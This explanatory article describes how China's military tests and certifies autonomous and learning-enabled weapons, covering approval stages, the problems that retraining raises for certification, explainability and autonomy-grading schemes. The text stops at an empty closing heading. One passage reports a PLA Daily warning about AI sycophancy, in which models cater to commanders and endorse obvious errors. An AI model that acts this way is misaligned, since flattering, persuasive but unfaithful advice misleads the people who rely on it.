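# How the Chinese military tests and certifies autonomous and learning-enabled systems

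## How the PLA approves equipment and why learned behavior strains the process

Test and appraisal (试验鉴定) is the process by which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, tests equipment and decides whether it may enter or stay in service. The process covers trucks and radars as well as drones. The PLA wants to field what Chinese writers call intelligent equipment (智能装备), meaning weapons and platforms that use artificial intelligence or act with some autonomy. Some of the behavior of such equipment comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers, so inspectors cannot check that behavior line by line against a design. The PLA, its universities and China's defense industry are still working out how to judge it.

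### Basic terms

Verification means checking that a product meets its written requirements. If a radar has to detect a fighter-sized aircraft at 200 kilometers, testers fly such an aircraft toward it and note how far away it is when a track first appears. Validation means checking that the product does its intended job for the people who use it. The same radar may pass on a quiet test range and still be of little use to a tired crew under jamming. Certification is an authority's formal decision that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use, for example that one type of helicopter may land on one class of ship in winds up to a set limit.

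Autonomy is the capacity to carry out a task without human help, and it comes in degrees. A naval mine that detonates when it senses a ship's magnetic field has a simple kind of autonomy, and it can run entirely on rules that an engineer wrote. Developers create a learning-enabled function by training software on data instead. For example, they can train camera software on thousands of labeled pictures to mark tanks in aerial images. Autonomy and learning often occur together, but a system can have one without the other. The camera software, for instance, may only advise a human operator.

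### Who takes part

- The Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission, the high command that Xi Jinping chairs, directs equipment policy and issues national military standards, known as GJBs (国军标).
- The services order equipment, station military representatives to oversee the contracts, and put the equipment into units.
- Test bases supply the ranges, instruments and crews for trials.
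- Military universities work out test methods and publish a good part of the open literature.
- State defense firms design and build the equipment, test it first themselves and help to draft the standards.

The department is a product of recent reform. In an interview on the military's news site 81.cn (2019), Wang Changqin described its creation as a way to strengthen centralized leadership over equipment. Wang also listed two quality measures: lifelong accountability for defects and building an "advanced and practical" test and appraisal system.

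### The regulations of February 2022

Xi signed the governing rules, the Regulations on the Test and Appraisal of Military Equipment, in February 2022. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022), the official notice, is a few sentences long. It describes the regulations as the fundamental rule for this work and says that they contain 56 articles in 11 chapters and took effect on February 10.

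According to Grevatt's *China introduces equipment testing guidelines*, published by the defense publisher Janes, the regulations cover appraisals of a project's status, performance tests over the life cycle, combat trials, in-service assessments and "installation assessments". Press Trust of India's *Chinese president Xi Jinping orders combat testing of military equipment*, which relays Chinese official media, also describes combat-oriented tests throughout the equipment's life. Grevatt adds that the drafters tied the regulations to "intelligentisation", Beijing's word for bringing intelligent systems into the military, so they had intelligent equipment in mind. However, neither account mentions a separate procedure for functions learned through training.

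The best-known reading of who decides comes from an outside analyst, Zhou Chenming of the Yuan Wang think tank in Beijing. He told Chan, in *China's military 'gets final say on weapons' with new combat-readiness rules*, that the rules' main purpose was to let the PLA make the final decision, since it is the consumer of the weapons. That is commentary, but an official document is consistent with it. *技术状态管理* (2022), a configuration management standard that the Equipment Development Department (中央军委装备发展部) issued five months later, assigns the organizing of both performance appraisal tests and operational tests to the military's purchasing and contract-supervision side, while the manufacturer only takes part.

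Other rules apply alongside the 2022 regulations. Global Times' *New regulations to provide PLA with rapid, combat-oriented equipment deliveries* describes procurement rules from late 2021 that cover the process from the first request for equipment to delivery. Revised rules on equipment research took effect on March 1, 2025, and Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) lists quality control and acceptance procedures among the subjects they cover.

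### The sequence of tests

The configuration management standard, GJB 3206B, in force since September 1, 2022, is also the clearest official source for the order of events in the approval process. Configuration management means knowing exactly what a product is at any moment and controlling every change to it. Testers need to know which version they are testing, so the department had to lay out the whole sequence.

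| Stage | What the testers want to know | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Performance verification tests (性能验证试验) | Is the developer's prototype ready for formal trials? | A fixed design for the prototypes that go to appraisal |
| Performance appraisal tests (性能鉴定试验) | Does the prototype meet its specification? | State appraisal (状态鉴定), which opens small-batch production |
| Operational tests (作战试验) | Does the equipment do its job in near-combat conditions? | Fielding approval (列装定型), which opens mass production |
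| In-service assessment (在役考核) | How does the equipment hold up in ordinary units? | A report and, where needed, changes to the design |

State appraisal and fielding approval are the nearest Chinese equivalents of certification. Some products need only the state appraisal. GJB 3206B also allows partial approval, through "restricted" and "trial" fielding, when a system reaches the last review with unresolved problems. The standard treats performance appraisal tests as verification and operational tests as validation, which closely matches the general definitions above.

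Operational testing is the stage that matters most for equipment that has to deal with an enemy. *国外电子战装备作战试验的发展及启示* (Wang, 2019) is an article on foreign electronic-warfare trials by a researcher at PLA Unit 91776. It defines operational testing as testing under near-combat and adversarial conditions to assess how effective and suitable the equipment is for its mission. *Analysis of operational test and case evaluation of USAF space equipment*, a Chinese study of American practice, describes it as a newly prescribed step and an extremely difficult one for space systems. The idea predates the 2022 regulations, since Wang's article appeared about three years earlier.

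*Research on the Design Method of Equipment in Service Assessment Subjects* (Zhou, 2022), a paper from the Army Academy of Armored Forces, proposes collecting data for in-service assessment during units' normal readiness work, training and exercises, without staging separate tests. For example, when an infantry fighting vehicle makes a long-distance move, assessors would record, among other things, how long it takes to drive off a railway flatcar by day and by night.

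Much of the practice is not public, because many GJBs are restricted and the PLA does not usually publish test reports or appraisal rulings. Open sources contain much more information about the order of the steps than about how boards have ruled on particular learned functions.

### What conventional approval assumes

The process depends on a written specification. GJB 3206B defines verification as showing, with objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements in its configuration documents. Verification therefore does not cover anything the documents leave out.

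The approval process also assumes that equipment will behave the same way each time. A few prototypes go through the trials, and the ruling then covers every unit the factory builds to the same drawings. This makes sense only if results from one day and place are a good guide to how the equipment will perform at other times and places.

The process also requires a fixed configuration, which the department describes as stable and "solidified" (固化). The department uses "baseline" to mean the set of functional and physical characteristics that the parties formally confirm at a given moment and then use as the reference for production, testing and any later change. There are three main baselines. The functional baseline specifies what the whole system must do, the allocated baseline divides those functions among its parts, and the product baseline specifies what the factory builds.

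### One target-recognition model, stage by stage

Suppose a firm develops a reconnaissance drone whose camera software marks armored vehicles for the operator. The software is a neural network, a program with millions of numbers set by training. The requirement is that it recognize armored vehicles from 3,000 meters in daylight 90 percent of the time.

The problems start with the specification. Engineers can turn a radar's required detection range into separate figures for transmitter power, antenna size and receiver noise. They can't divide a network's requirement this way, so it applies only to the network as a whole, and no document states which of the network's parameters identify a tank. The meaning of the 90 percent figure also depends on the test images. A test set full of tanks in open desert will give a higher score than one full of tanks at the edge of a wood. In practice, the choice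 of training and test images determines much of what the written requirement was supposed to determine.

The performance appraisal tests come next, and they raise the question of repeatability. A network that has finished training will usually return the same answer if given the same image twice. But a drone in flight never records the same image twice, because the sun moves, the aircraft tilts, and dust settles on the hull. A small change of this kind can switch the output from "tank" to "truck".

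If a device works in 59 out of 59 independent trials, testers can state with 95 percent confidence that it works at least 95 percent of the time, because a device that worked exactly 95 percent of the time would have just under a 5 percent chance of passing them all (0.95^59). That conclusion holds only for the mix of conditions in the trials. Testers can reproduce the conditions of use fairly easily for a fuse on a test bench, but the drone's conditions depend partly on what the enemy does.

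Methods that save on trials run into a related difficulty. Zhou's proposal for in-service assessment uses orthogonal design, a way of choosing a small, balanced subset from all possible combinations of conditions. Four factors with three settings each give 81 combinations, and nine well-chosen runs are enough to estimate the effect of each factor if the factors do not interact. Where they do, Zhou sets aside extra columns in the plan for the interactions. The tester has to know in advance which interactions matter, however. That is reasonable for a vehicle leaving a flatcar. A recognition model may work in snow and work at dusk, and then fail in snow at dusk, for reasons that nobody foresaw. (Zhou's method is for ordinary equipment; the paper makes no claim about learned functions.)

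In the operational tests, the opposing side puts up camouflage nets and parks decoys. If the model misses half the tanks under a new type of net, the testers still know little about how it will perform against the next type. With a radar, they could at least extrapolate from one jammer to a stronger one, because the physics is known.

If the drone is approved for fielding anyway, its fixed configuration causes no trouble at first. Copies of a frozen network are identical, unlike castings or engines. Military representatives inspect ordered equipment before accepting it, under the standard *装备检验验收要求* (Li, Jiao et al., 2023), and confirming that each drone carries the approved file would be one of their easier checks.

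### What happens after retraining

During the first winter, units report that the drone misses vehicles in snow, so the firm adds snowy images to the training data and retrains the network. It is then unclear whether the drone is still the system that the PLA approved.

GJB 3206B's annex on changes has an entry for upgrading the "algorithm model" (算法模型) of embedded software whose version was already frozen. After fielding approval, such an upgrade is a special-class change, which ranks above Classes I to III. It has to go through the procedure for starting a development project, and it usually needs a "targeted" state appraisal, though no new fielding approval. The equipment keeps its designation and gains a suffix, so the standard's hypothetical A7 becomes the A7-10. An ordinary upgrade of functional software on a production batch is a Class I change. It also usually needs a targeted state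 appraisal, but it stays within the production order. "Algorithm model" isn't specific to machine learning and would presumably cover a better ballistic formula as well as a retrained network.

So a standard now in force provides a route on paper, but how much a targeted appraisal should retest remains open. When a programmer rewrites one module of conventional software, colleagues can usually trace which functions depend on it and retest those. Retraining, by contrast, can change parameters throughout a neural network. A version that performs better in snow may make new errors on sand, so the old sand results no longer prove how it performs there. A cautious appraiser would repeat every test, but that is slow and expensive, and the appraisal would no longer be targeted. An appraiser who repeats only some tests needs to justify relying on the old results for the rest.

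The same uncertainty arises if the firm retrains the model during trials. The department classifies fixes to test prototypes partly by whether they affect the trial's main conclusions, with Class I for fixes that do and Class II for the rest. Nobody can be sure which class the retraining belongs in until the trial has been run again.

A drone that kept learning in service would be an even harder case, because each aircraft would drift away from the approved baseline in its own direction. GJB 3206B requires units to undo temporary modifications after a task unless they get permission to keep them, and a network that adjusts itself in flight fits badly with that rule. The obvious remedy is to forbid learning in the field and release new versions at planned intervals. The standard could accommodate this because it already provides for development in increments, each with its own baselines and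 state appraisal. However, the other side could change its nets between releases.

### Three difficulties from the American debate

Chinese military researchers knew of these problems well before the 2022 regulations. In *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test* (2020), Liang, Hou and colleagues at the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an list three difficulties that they attribute to US military thinking, and accept all three as real obstacles to testing drone swarms. Their source is a 2017 Chinese article about American practice, so the list is good evidence of what Chinese researchers took from the American debate but weaker evidence of the US position itself.

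Autonomous systems raise new questions for testers about cognition and decision-making. Such a system has to interpret a vague threat and adapt its choices while an opponent acts against it, and the established methods were not designed to test that. The camera in the example is fairly easy to score because testers can check whether the photograph shows a tank. They have no comparable correct answer for whether a drone should turn back from a threat it can't identify.

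Another problem is that the space in which the algorithm works is large and opaque. Liang and colleagues write that testers cannot search through all the links between input and output, so they find it hard to predict what the system will do or explain why it did it. The number of possible grayscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 24,000 digits. A test program can sample only a tiny fraction of these images, and without some insight into how the network works, it is hard to tell how far a result on one image applies to similar ones.

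The remaining difficulty is testing groups of different autonomous machines that organize themselves. Liang and colleagues expect cooperation, competition and mutual learning to emerge among the machines and to strongly affect whether the group survives and succeeds. Existing test methods grew out of information theory, control theory and computing, but for this group behavior they look to sociology, the study of complex networks and chaos theory. That approach is very different from checking equipment against a table of required detection ranges. Two drones that have each passed appraisal may, once linked, behave in ways that neither appraisal covered.

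## What Chinese defense writers say a system must show before it is trusted

An appraisal board that cannot check a neural network against its design needs other grounds for trusting it. Individual Chinese defense writers have suggested many in journal articles and newspaper commentary, but none of their proposals has the force of a military standard. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Bresnick (2024) grouped these writers' concerns about current systems under six properties.

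### The six properties

Bresnick reports what the writers fear and leaves the terms mostly undefined, so the definitions below follow ordinary engineering usage.

| Property | What it means | A failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | People can trace and understand why the system gave a particular output | A commander cannot tell good advice from bad, and follows the bad |
| Controllability | People can limit the system, change its task and stop it | A drone presses its attack after a recall order |
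| Reliability | The system does its job consistently under the stated conditions | A camera misses tanks on an ordinary clear day |
| Robustness | The system keeps working when conditions change or an enemy interferes | Snow, jamming or tampered training data ruins its performance |
| Predictability | People can foresee what the system will do in a given situation | A vehicle turns where nobody expected and hits friendly troops |
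| Absence of bias | Errors do not fall systematically on one kind of object or situation | A model that saw few fishing boats in training labels them as warships |

A system can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a camera that never detects tanks in fog is predictable, because users know not to rely on it there, but it is useless in those conditions. A drone that finds its targets in all weather is still uncontrollable if it does not respond to its operator's commands.

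Testers can check most of the list from outside. They can count errors, repeat a trial in snow, or send a recall order and time the response. Explainability is different, because a tally of hits and misses doesn't reveal why the system hit or missed. It also has the most entries in Bresnick's table of concerns, eight, against one for bias. (The entries are examples, so the numbers are only a rough guide to what the writers care about.)

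### How the CSET study worked

Bresnick searched CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic journals, for articles from 2020 through 2022, pairing words for AI or machine learning with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". After discarding irrelevant results, Bresnick read 130 articles in full and logged in detail the 59 that discussed barriers to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, defense industry authors 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

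The search term "strategic stability" brings in scholars of international relations, so many of the fears in the study are about escalation, such as unreliable weapons making a great-power war more likely or biased image recognition causing false alarms. An engineer's article on how to score a sensor trial might contain none of the search terms.

Criticizing the PLA may hurt an author's career, so Bresnick also counted a recommendation to develop something as evidence of a gap. That is reasonable, but researchers everywhere recommend more work in their own specialty, so Bresnick probably counted some gaps that the authors did not mean to report.

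Bresnick lists several limits of the study. The authors' perceptions may not match reality. Civilian authors may know little about secret programs, and PLA authors may be unaware of the latest work or unable to discuss it. Censorship and self-censorship could skew the sample, and the database may miss newer or specialized journals. The authors were writing for Chinese colleagues, however, so they had little reason to mislead foreigners. Bresnick does not claim that they influence the PLA. The sample ends in December 2022, less than a year after the new test and appraisal regulations took effect, so it can provide little evidence of what those regulations changed.

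The writers expect AI to transform war and want the PLA to have it, yet most of those who discuss its shortcomings question whether anyone can use it responsibly and effectively in its current state. They worry both that operators will reject systems they don't understand and that operators will rely on AI too much. Two authors at Tsinghua University wrote in 2021 that Chinese military intelligence was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. Some of the technical complaints are now dated, though the one about explanation is less so. Writers of that period described AI as unable to reason beyond calculation, which is a poor description of the leading models of 2026.

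### The shortage of combat data

China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and Li Bo-xia and colleagues, one of the groups Bresnick cites, worry that the country lacks the combat data to train intelligent weapons. Exercises could supply data instead, but they lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a model trained on them may behave differently in war. Simulations take time and money. Two authors at the Dalian Naval Academy add that some military data exists on paper and people seldom digitize it.

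A war would not entirely solve this. Li and colleagues argue that the confusion of battle and enemy deception make it hard to label combat data credibly. A drone may film a burning vehicle that nobody can inspect to see whether it was a tank or a plywood decoy. Testers score a system's output against ground truth, an independent and more accurate measurement, so a wrong label can spoil the test as well as the training.

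The writers suggest several ways around the shortage. Engineers could expand small datasets artificially, adapt a model from a similar problem, build human knowledge into the system, or bring in commercial firms that specialize in data. These methods may well produce better models, but they help testers less. If engineers make winter pictures by running summer ones through a program, and then test the model on pictures from the same program, a high score shows only that the model can handle simulated snow. It could still fail in real snow, because the people who made the pictures may have left out whatever causes trouble in the field.

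PLA writers were still asking for data in 2026. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Sizov, 2026) summarizes an article in *China Military Science*, the Academy of Military Science's journal, by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wants the PLA to gather enormous amounts of combat data. *把握军事智能体建设规律* (Kong, Chen and Sun, 2026), a commentary on military AI agents in the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, calls for high-quality datasets that span many battlefields, targets and scenarios.

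### Doubts about testing

The writers in the CSET study generally agree that testing is essential for trust, but they see several obstacles to it. Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang, in an article on arms control for autonomous weapons, argue that such weapons cannot be fully evaluated because nobody can test them in every possible scenario. They add that the tests can be unsafe. A range crew can reduce the danger by fencing off the area and standing ready to stop the weapon, but the weapon is then tested under tighter limits than it would have in war.

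Others complain that trials are expensive and lack standards. Without a common standard, a buyer can't compare scores from two institutes that used different test images. Xue Ying and Fang Chao of Tsinghua point out that it is also hard to measure a system's intelligence, and hard to trust a system whose intelligence nobody can verify. Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang want every supplier to test its part rigorously before anyone links the parts.

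Some of these points rest on a single article each, according to Bresnick's notes. The claims about untestable scenarios and unsafe tests both come from Niu and Wang, and the point about measuring intelligence comes from Xue and Fang. The complaints about cost and missing standards have wider support, with four articles cited for the two together. Most of the writers also spend more time proposing test regimes than analyzing existing ones, so the study is better evidence of what they want than of what test bases do.

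By 2026 researchers had turned to the problem of analyzing trial results. Jin and Bao (2026), in *基于大模型的智能系统试验数据分析技术初探*, argue that traditional methods struggle with the large and varied data that trials of military intelligent systems produce. They propose an analysis system built on a large language model, together with techniques for separating causes from coincidences. The proposal is an early one, and an appraiser who used it would be relying on one learned system to decide whether to trust another. The appraiser would first need grounds for trusting the system that does the analysis.

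### What PLA Daily asked for in 2026

PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission. Lim (2026) points out in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that nothing appears in the newspaper without authorization, so its articles are good evidence of positions the institution accepts but poor evidence of what officers privately believe. The articles are commentary and do not set test requirements.

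Kong, Chen and Sun put control first. They write that military agents become less predictable as they become more autonomous, and they want developers to build in several "safety valves" and emergency mechanisms. They do not ask for explanations or test results. They also describe continued learning in combat as a defining feature of such agents, although approval depends on a fixed configuration.

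In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (2026), Zhang Xicheng argues that even the most advanced weapon will hardly become real combat capability if it stays in laboratories and on display stands and never faces an opponent. Zhang calls for realistic training, which would test new tactics along with the machines. PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* (2026) adds that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command as well as technology.

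In *在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能* (2026), Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan discuss software that drafts plans for commanders. They warn against obeying the algorithm in everything and call the human the last and most important "gate". They write that people should step in at once and take back the decision if the system's instructions conflict with the logic of the operational design.

### Explanation or tested performance

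Much of the technical literature treats explanation as a condition for use. Researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an and a mechanical and electrical engineering institute in Xianyang study drones that fly alongside a piloted aircraft and learn by deep reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *面向智能空战有人/无人机协同可解释方法*). They call the learned strategies "difficult to interpret and trust" and consider explanation essential for intelligent air combat. Explanation also matters for responsibility. PLA Daily (2026), in *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战*, assigns final responsibility to humans, and a commander who has to answer for a decision needs some basis for accepting the machine's output.

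The opposite position is that a system with a good enough record in realistic trials should be trusted, whether or not anyone understands how it works. Zhang Xicheng comes close to this position, but argues only that trials are necessary. The stronger claim has a respectable precedent in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years on the strength of its results before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Weapons differ from aspirin, however, because an enemy studies them and changes its behavior to defeat them. A recognition model that finds tanks mainly by the tracks they leave in mud may also do very well in trials on muddy ground and fail on a paved road. An accurate explanation of how the model finds tanks would warn testers of this weakness even if they held every trial on muddy ground.

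So the case for explanation depends on whether it gives someone information they can act on. That varies a good deal between uses.

An explanation that officers can check is very useful when a decision aid proposes a plan for, say, tomorrow's river crossing, because staff have hours to examine it. If the aid recommends the northern ford because the southern bank looks heavily defended, they can send a drone to look at the southern bank. Performance records are weak evidence here, because a successful crossing doesn't show how the other ford would have gone, and a war has few crossings to average over.

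Explanation matters most when the advice looks wrong. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) ask whether a commander would risk thousands of lives on a strategy that goes against all their training and experience. Under Sun and Li's rule, the commander would take back the decision. That is safe when the aid is mistaken, but its advice may also conflict with the plan because it reflects something the staff missed. A reason the commander can check helps them tell the two cases apart.

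Explanations become less useful relative to testing when a decision aid has to work quickly. *基于可解释分层强化学习的防空反导策略优化* (Liu, Yang and Huang, 2026) describes an aid for air and missile defense designed at Nanjing University of Science and Technology. One layer of the software ranks incoming targets, another assigns interceptors, and an added module gives staff officers what the paper calls a transparent basis for the decision. In the paper's experiments, the aid beat six other methods on measures such as interceptions and ammunition use. Those results concern the quality of the decisions, and an officer with twenty seconds to act may have no time to study the reasons for them. Testers, however, can run thousands of simulated raids and count how many targets get through. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), an American commentary, suggests judging how well people and machines work together,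 which would mean including the officers in the test.

A missile seeker, the sensor and processor that find and follow the target, leaves no time for review. If it detects a ship nine kilometers away while flying at 900 meters per second, it will hit in ten seconds, so an explanation sent to the launching crew would be useless. The crew has to rely on earlier trials and on limits set before launch, such as a search area and a list of permitted targets.

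If a seeker chases decoys in trials, engineers still need to know what attracted it before they can fix it. Ning Liyue and Hu Shiyou, whose article on evaluating seekers under jamming is in the CSET sample, complain that machine learning is hard to explain, and they also want standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles. Both concerns make sense for a seeker, because engineers use explanations to find faults and the board rules on performance. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises the legal question of whether a process whose outcome nobody can explain can count as discriminating between lawful and unlawful targets. A low error rate in trials is relevant, but it doesn't explain why the seeker chose a particular ship.

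### Faithful and persuasive explanations

An explanation is faithful if the factors it names really produced the output, and persuasive if the operator believes it. Suppose a drone's camera software marks a tank and highlights the turret as the reason. The operator believes it, since people recognize tanks by their turrets. An engineer then edits the turret out of the picture, and the software still reports a tank. When the engineer removes the tracks in the mud, the software stops reporting a tank, so the explanation was persuasive but not faithful.

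The method of Xiong and colleagues shows how much work it takes to explain a drone's decisions faithfully. They first use a probabilistic model to find the key decision points in a drone's flight, and then calculate Shapley values, which divide credit among the inputs. Suppose a drone's score for attacking is 0.2 without data on the enemy's range or speed, 0.5 with range alone, 0.4 with speed alone, and 0.9 with both. Adding range raises the score by 0.3 if it comes first and by 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Speed's value, calculated the same way, is 0.3, and the two values add up to the total rise of 0.7.

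The arithmetic is exact, but a network normally needs a value for every input, so engineers have to replace the "unknown" range with something else, perhaps an average or a random value. Their choice can change the credit. The air defense aid relies partly on LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behavior around one case. The simple model can be accurate near that case but misleading further away.

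Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports on a PLA Daily article about a further risk, that models may cater to their users and even endorse obvious errors. If such a model explains its reasoning in fluent prose, it could give a commander convincing reasons for a plan the commander already preferred, even if the plan is flawed.

Bresnick notes that 可解释性 can mean either "explainability" or "interpretability", so the term alone does not show which kind of explanation a writer wants. English-speaking researchers often reserve "interpretability" for understanding a model's inner workings. A test base could run a simple trial to check whether a drone's explanations reflect how it reached its advice or merely persuade pilots to accept it. One group of pilots would receive the drone's real explanations, and another would receive explanations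 shuffled from other flights. If both groups accepted the drone's advice equally often and caught its mistakes equally rarely, the real explanations would not be helping pilots judge the advice.

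## Grading autonomy and combining test results into one score

Chinese engineers have tried to grade the intelligence of autonomous systems despite complaints that it is hard to measure. A test program for a single drone can produce hundreds of results, and a board comparing two drones would prefer a summary. Researchers have proposed autonomy levels, which rank a system by what it can do without human help, and composite scores, which combine many measurements into one number. Most of the work on levels starts from two American schemes.

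### The ten American levels

The US Department of Defense included a ten-level scale in its 2005 roadmap for unmanned aircraft. The directors of the armed services' research laboratories had adopted the scale to measure how sophisticated such aircraft are.

| Level | Name |
|---|---|
| 1 | Remotely guided |
| 2 | Real-time health diagnosis |
| 3 | Adapts to failures and flight conditions |
| 4 | Onboard route replanning |
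| 5 | Group coordination |
| 6 | Group tactical replanning |
| 7 | Group tactical goals |
| 8 | Distributed control |
| 9 | Group strategic goals |
| 10 | Fully autonomous swarms |

The roadmap's chart puts the Predator, a drone then in wide use, near level 2. Levels 5 and up describe aircraft working in groups, so a drone that flies alone cannot get past level 4, however good its judgment. The level names also describe what an aircraft does, not how well it does it, so a drone that replans its route on board still counts as having onboard route replanning even if it regularly picks a bad route.

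### ALFUS and its three axes

In 2003 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, formed a working group to describe autonomy more fully. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyze, communicate, plan, decide and act to achieve its assigned goals. The framework describes that ability along three axes: the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment, and the system's independence from people.

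NIST uses a washing machine to explain the need for three axes. The machine needs no human help during a wash, but its task and surroundings are so simple that nobody would call it highly autonomous. In ALFUS, "level of autonomy" refers only to human independence, and the other two axes describe the context.

Each axis has its own measurements. For human independence, testers can record the share of mission time during which an operator intervenes, or how much of the plan people wrote beforehand. They can also record the level at which people give orders, from assigning a whole mission down to moving individual servos. Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks and how closely machines have to work together.

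The working group proposed scoring the environment by dividing the number of choices open to a robot by the number of correct ones. In a flat, empty field, every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. At a junction where only one of four roads leads to the goal, it is 4. If no choice works, the ratio is infinite. A narrow bridge with one way across also has a ratio of 1, even though a vehicle barely narrower than the bridge may fall off. The group therefore added a separate rating for how difficult each solution is to carry out.

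The score for each axis is a weighted average of its measurements. Averaging the three axis scores gives a single overall score, which NIST calls "probably an over-simplified index".

Two of the group's choices matter for learning-enabled weapons. It left open whether learning is a basic autonomous capability. It also excluded missiles from its definition of unmanned systems, so the framework does not cover missile seekers. ALFUS does not distinguish a programmed function from a trained one if they perform alike in the tests. NIST has since stopped updating the project's web page, *Autonomy Levels For Unmanned Systems* (2010).

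### Chinese adaptations

In *UAV Autonomous Control Levels and System Structure* (2011), Chen, Wei and colleagues from Beihang University and the state aircraft maker AVIC revised the ten-level scale for Chinese drones. They reasoned that a drone's level should match the intelligent behavior of the pilot it replaces. They removed level 8, distributed control, because they did not consider it an intelligent activity, and they renamed levels after their military functions. They wanted the scale to show how advanced China's drones were and to guide further development, a more modest purpose than deciding whether to field a drone.

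Comparing a drone with a pilot makes the scale easier for officers to read, but it can also mislead them, because a machine may have only some of the abilities that go together in people. An officer can assume that a pilot who flies well in formation can also tell a bus from a missile launcher, but a drone that flies just as well may not be able to.

Li, Tang and colleagues give the fullest account for ground vehicles in their 2015 review, *Autonomy Evaluation Methods for the Autonomous Ground Vehicles*. The lead author worked at the PLA University of Science and Technology. Most of the methods they review are foreign, and they regret that these methods have not developed into a systematic approach.

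Early testers mainly counted how often people had to step in. In 1995 Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab 5 drove itself for 2,797 miles of a 2,840-mile trip across North America, or 98.5 percent of the way. But people still worked the brake and throttle, so the figure really describes the steering. A later program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made comparisons fairer by having every team install its system on the same model of all-terrain vehicle. Testers then compared manual, remote and autonomous driving in forest, grassland, desert and mountains. (DARPA's 2007 city race scored vehicles partly through penalties.)

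Li and colleagues also discuss methods that, like ALFUS, rate a system along several axes. They object that the three ALFUS axes are not always independent. Heavy traffic, for example, complicates both the environment and the mission and gives the operator more reasons to intervene, so an average of the three axes would count it several times. NIST's own list of factors that make a mission complex includes the requirements for human independence, which supports the objection.

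The review also describes an alternative, a cobweb diagram in which each axis radiates from the center and represents one aspect of autonomy, graded on nine levels of technological maturity. The evaluator marks the vehicle's level on every axis and joins the marks. A vehicle with excellent sensors and poor planning gets a lopsided web, whereas an average would hide the weakness. The levels measure only how mature the technology is, so a high level for a sensor doesn't show that it suits the job.

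Another approach calculates autonomy directly. The review gives a formula that Curtin and colleagues proposed for collision avoidance among several unmanned vehicles:

A = Cₙ × (S_C/E)⁻ⁱ × (S_T/T)⁻ʲ

Here Cₙ is the complexity of the task, S_C/E is the ratio of control input to all the information involved, and S_T/T is the share of the task time spent under control. The analyst sets i and j in advance. If both are 1, a task of complexity 2 with 10 percent control input and 20 percent controlled time gives 2 × 10 × 5 = 100. Halving the controlled time doubles the result to 200. As human control approaches zero, the result grows without limit, so even NIST's washing machine would get a very high score.

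The review treats effectiveness separately from autonomy. Its preferred model multiplies a system's availability at the start, its dependability during the task and its capability to do the task. The full model uses a vector and two matrices, but single numbers show the idea. Suppose a vehicle is ready 90 percent of the time, keeps working through 80 percent of the missions it starts, and succeeds in 70 percent of those. Its effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. None of the three numbers depends on whether a person or a computer is driving, so a remote-controlled vehicle can score higher than an autonomous one.

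### Two later reviews and the missing standard

In *Review of UAV Autonomous Grade Evaluation*, a study from Northwestern Polytechnical University, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023) still describe evaluating autonomy as a new challenge in judging a drone's combat effectiveness. They compare Chinese and foreign methods by what each evaluates and what need it serves, and find difficulties in both choosing indicators and designing the evaluation. Comparing methods by need is useful because a laboratory director planning research and a commander choosing a drone for a patrol need different information from a grade.

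Liu, Dou and Wang (2024) explicitly draw a similar distinction in *Overview of Development of Autonomous Evaluation Architecture for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. They work at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, which designs combat aircraft, and propose a Chinese framework with autonomous air combat in mind. It would consider each stage of combat from both the engineer's and the combatant's point of view. During an approach to a target, for instance, an engineer might ask which functions run without a data link, while a pilot flying alongside might ask whether the drone will hold its position if the formation turns suddenly.

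*Beyond Pixie Dust* (Deptula, Penny and Olsen, 2022), an American proposal from two years earlier, has the same division. It drew up five levels of drone autonomy from the views of warfighters and engineers, and a Taiwanese defense journal published a Chinese translation that August. The Shenyang authors may still have arrived at the division independently.

No public GJB or Chinese national standard appears to set autonomy levels for military systems, though a restricted GJB could exist. In *A Review of Research on Classification Standards for UAV Autonomous Control*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2025) describe existing ways of grading drone autonomy as inconsistent and call for a consensus. Their main concern is a civil one, the growing commercial use of low-altitude airspace.

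Civil standards bodies have got further, at least in two drafts, neither of which is a military requirement. ISO's *Levels of automation of flight control subsystems for uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS)* (2026), a draft international standard for civil drones, has six levels, from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy). The levels are based on how people and machines divide the work, so they measure roughly the same thing as ALFUS's human-independence axis. In China, the China Road Traffic Safety Association's *Taxonomy of Autonomation Level for Autonomous Road Transportation Systems* (2025) is a draft group standard for road transport.

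### How judgments become weights

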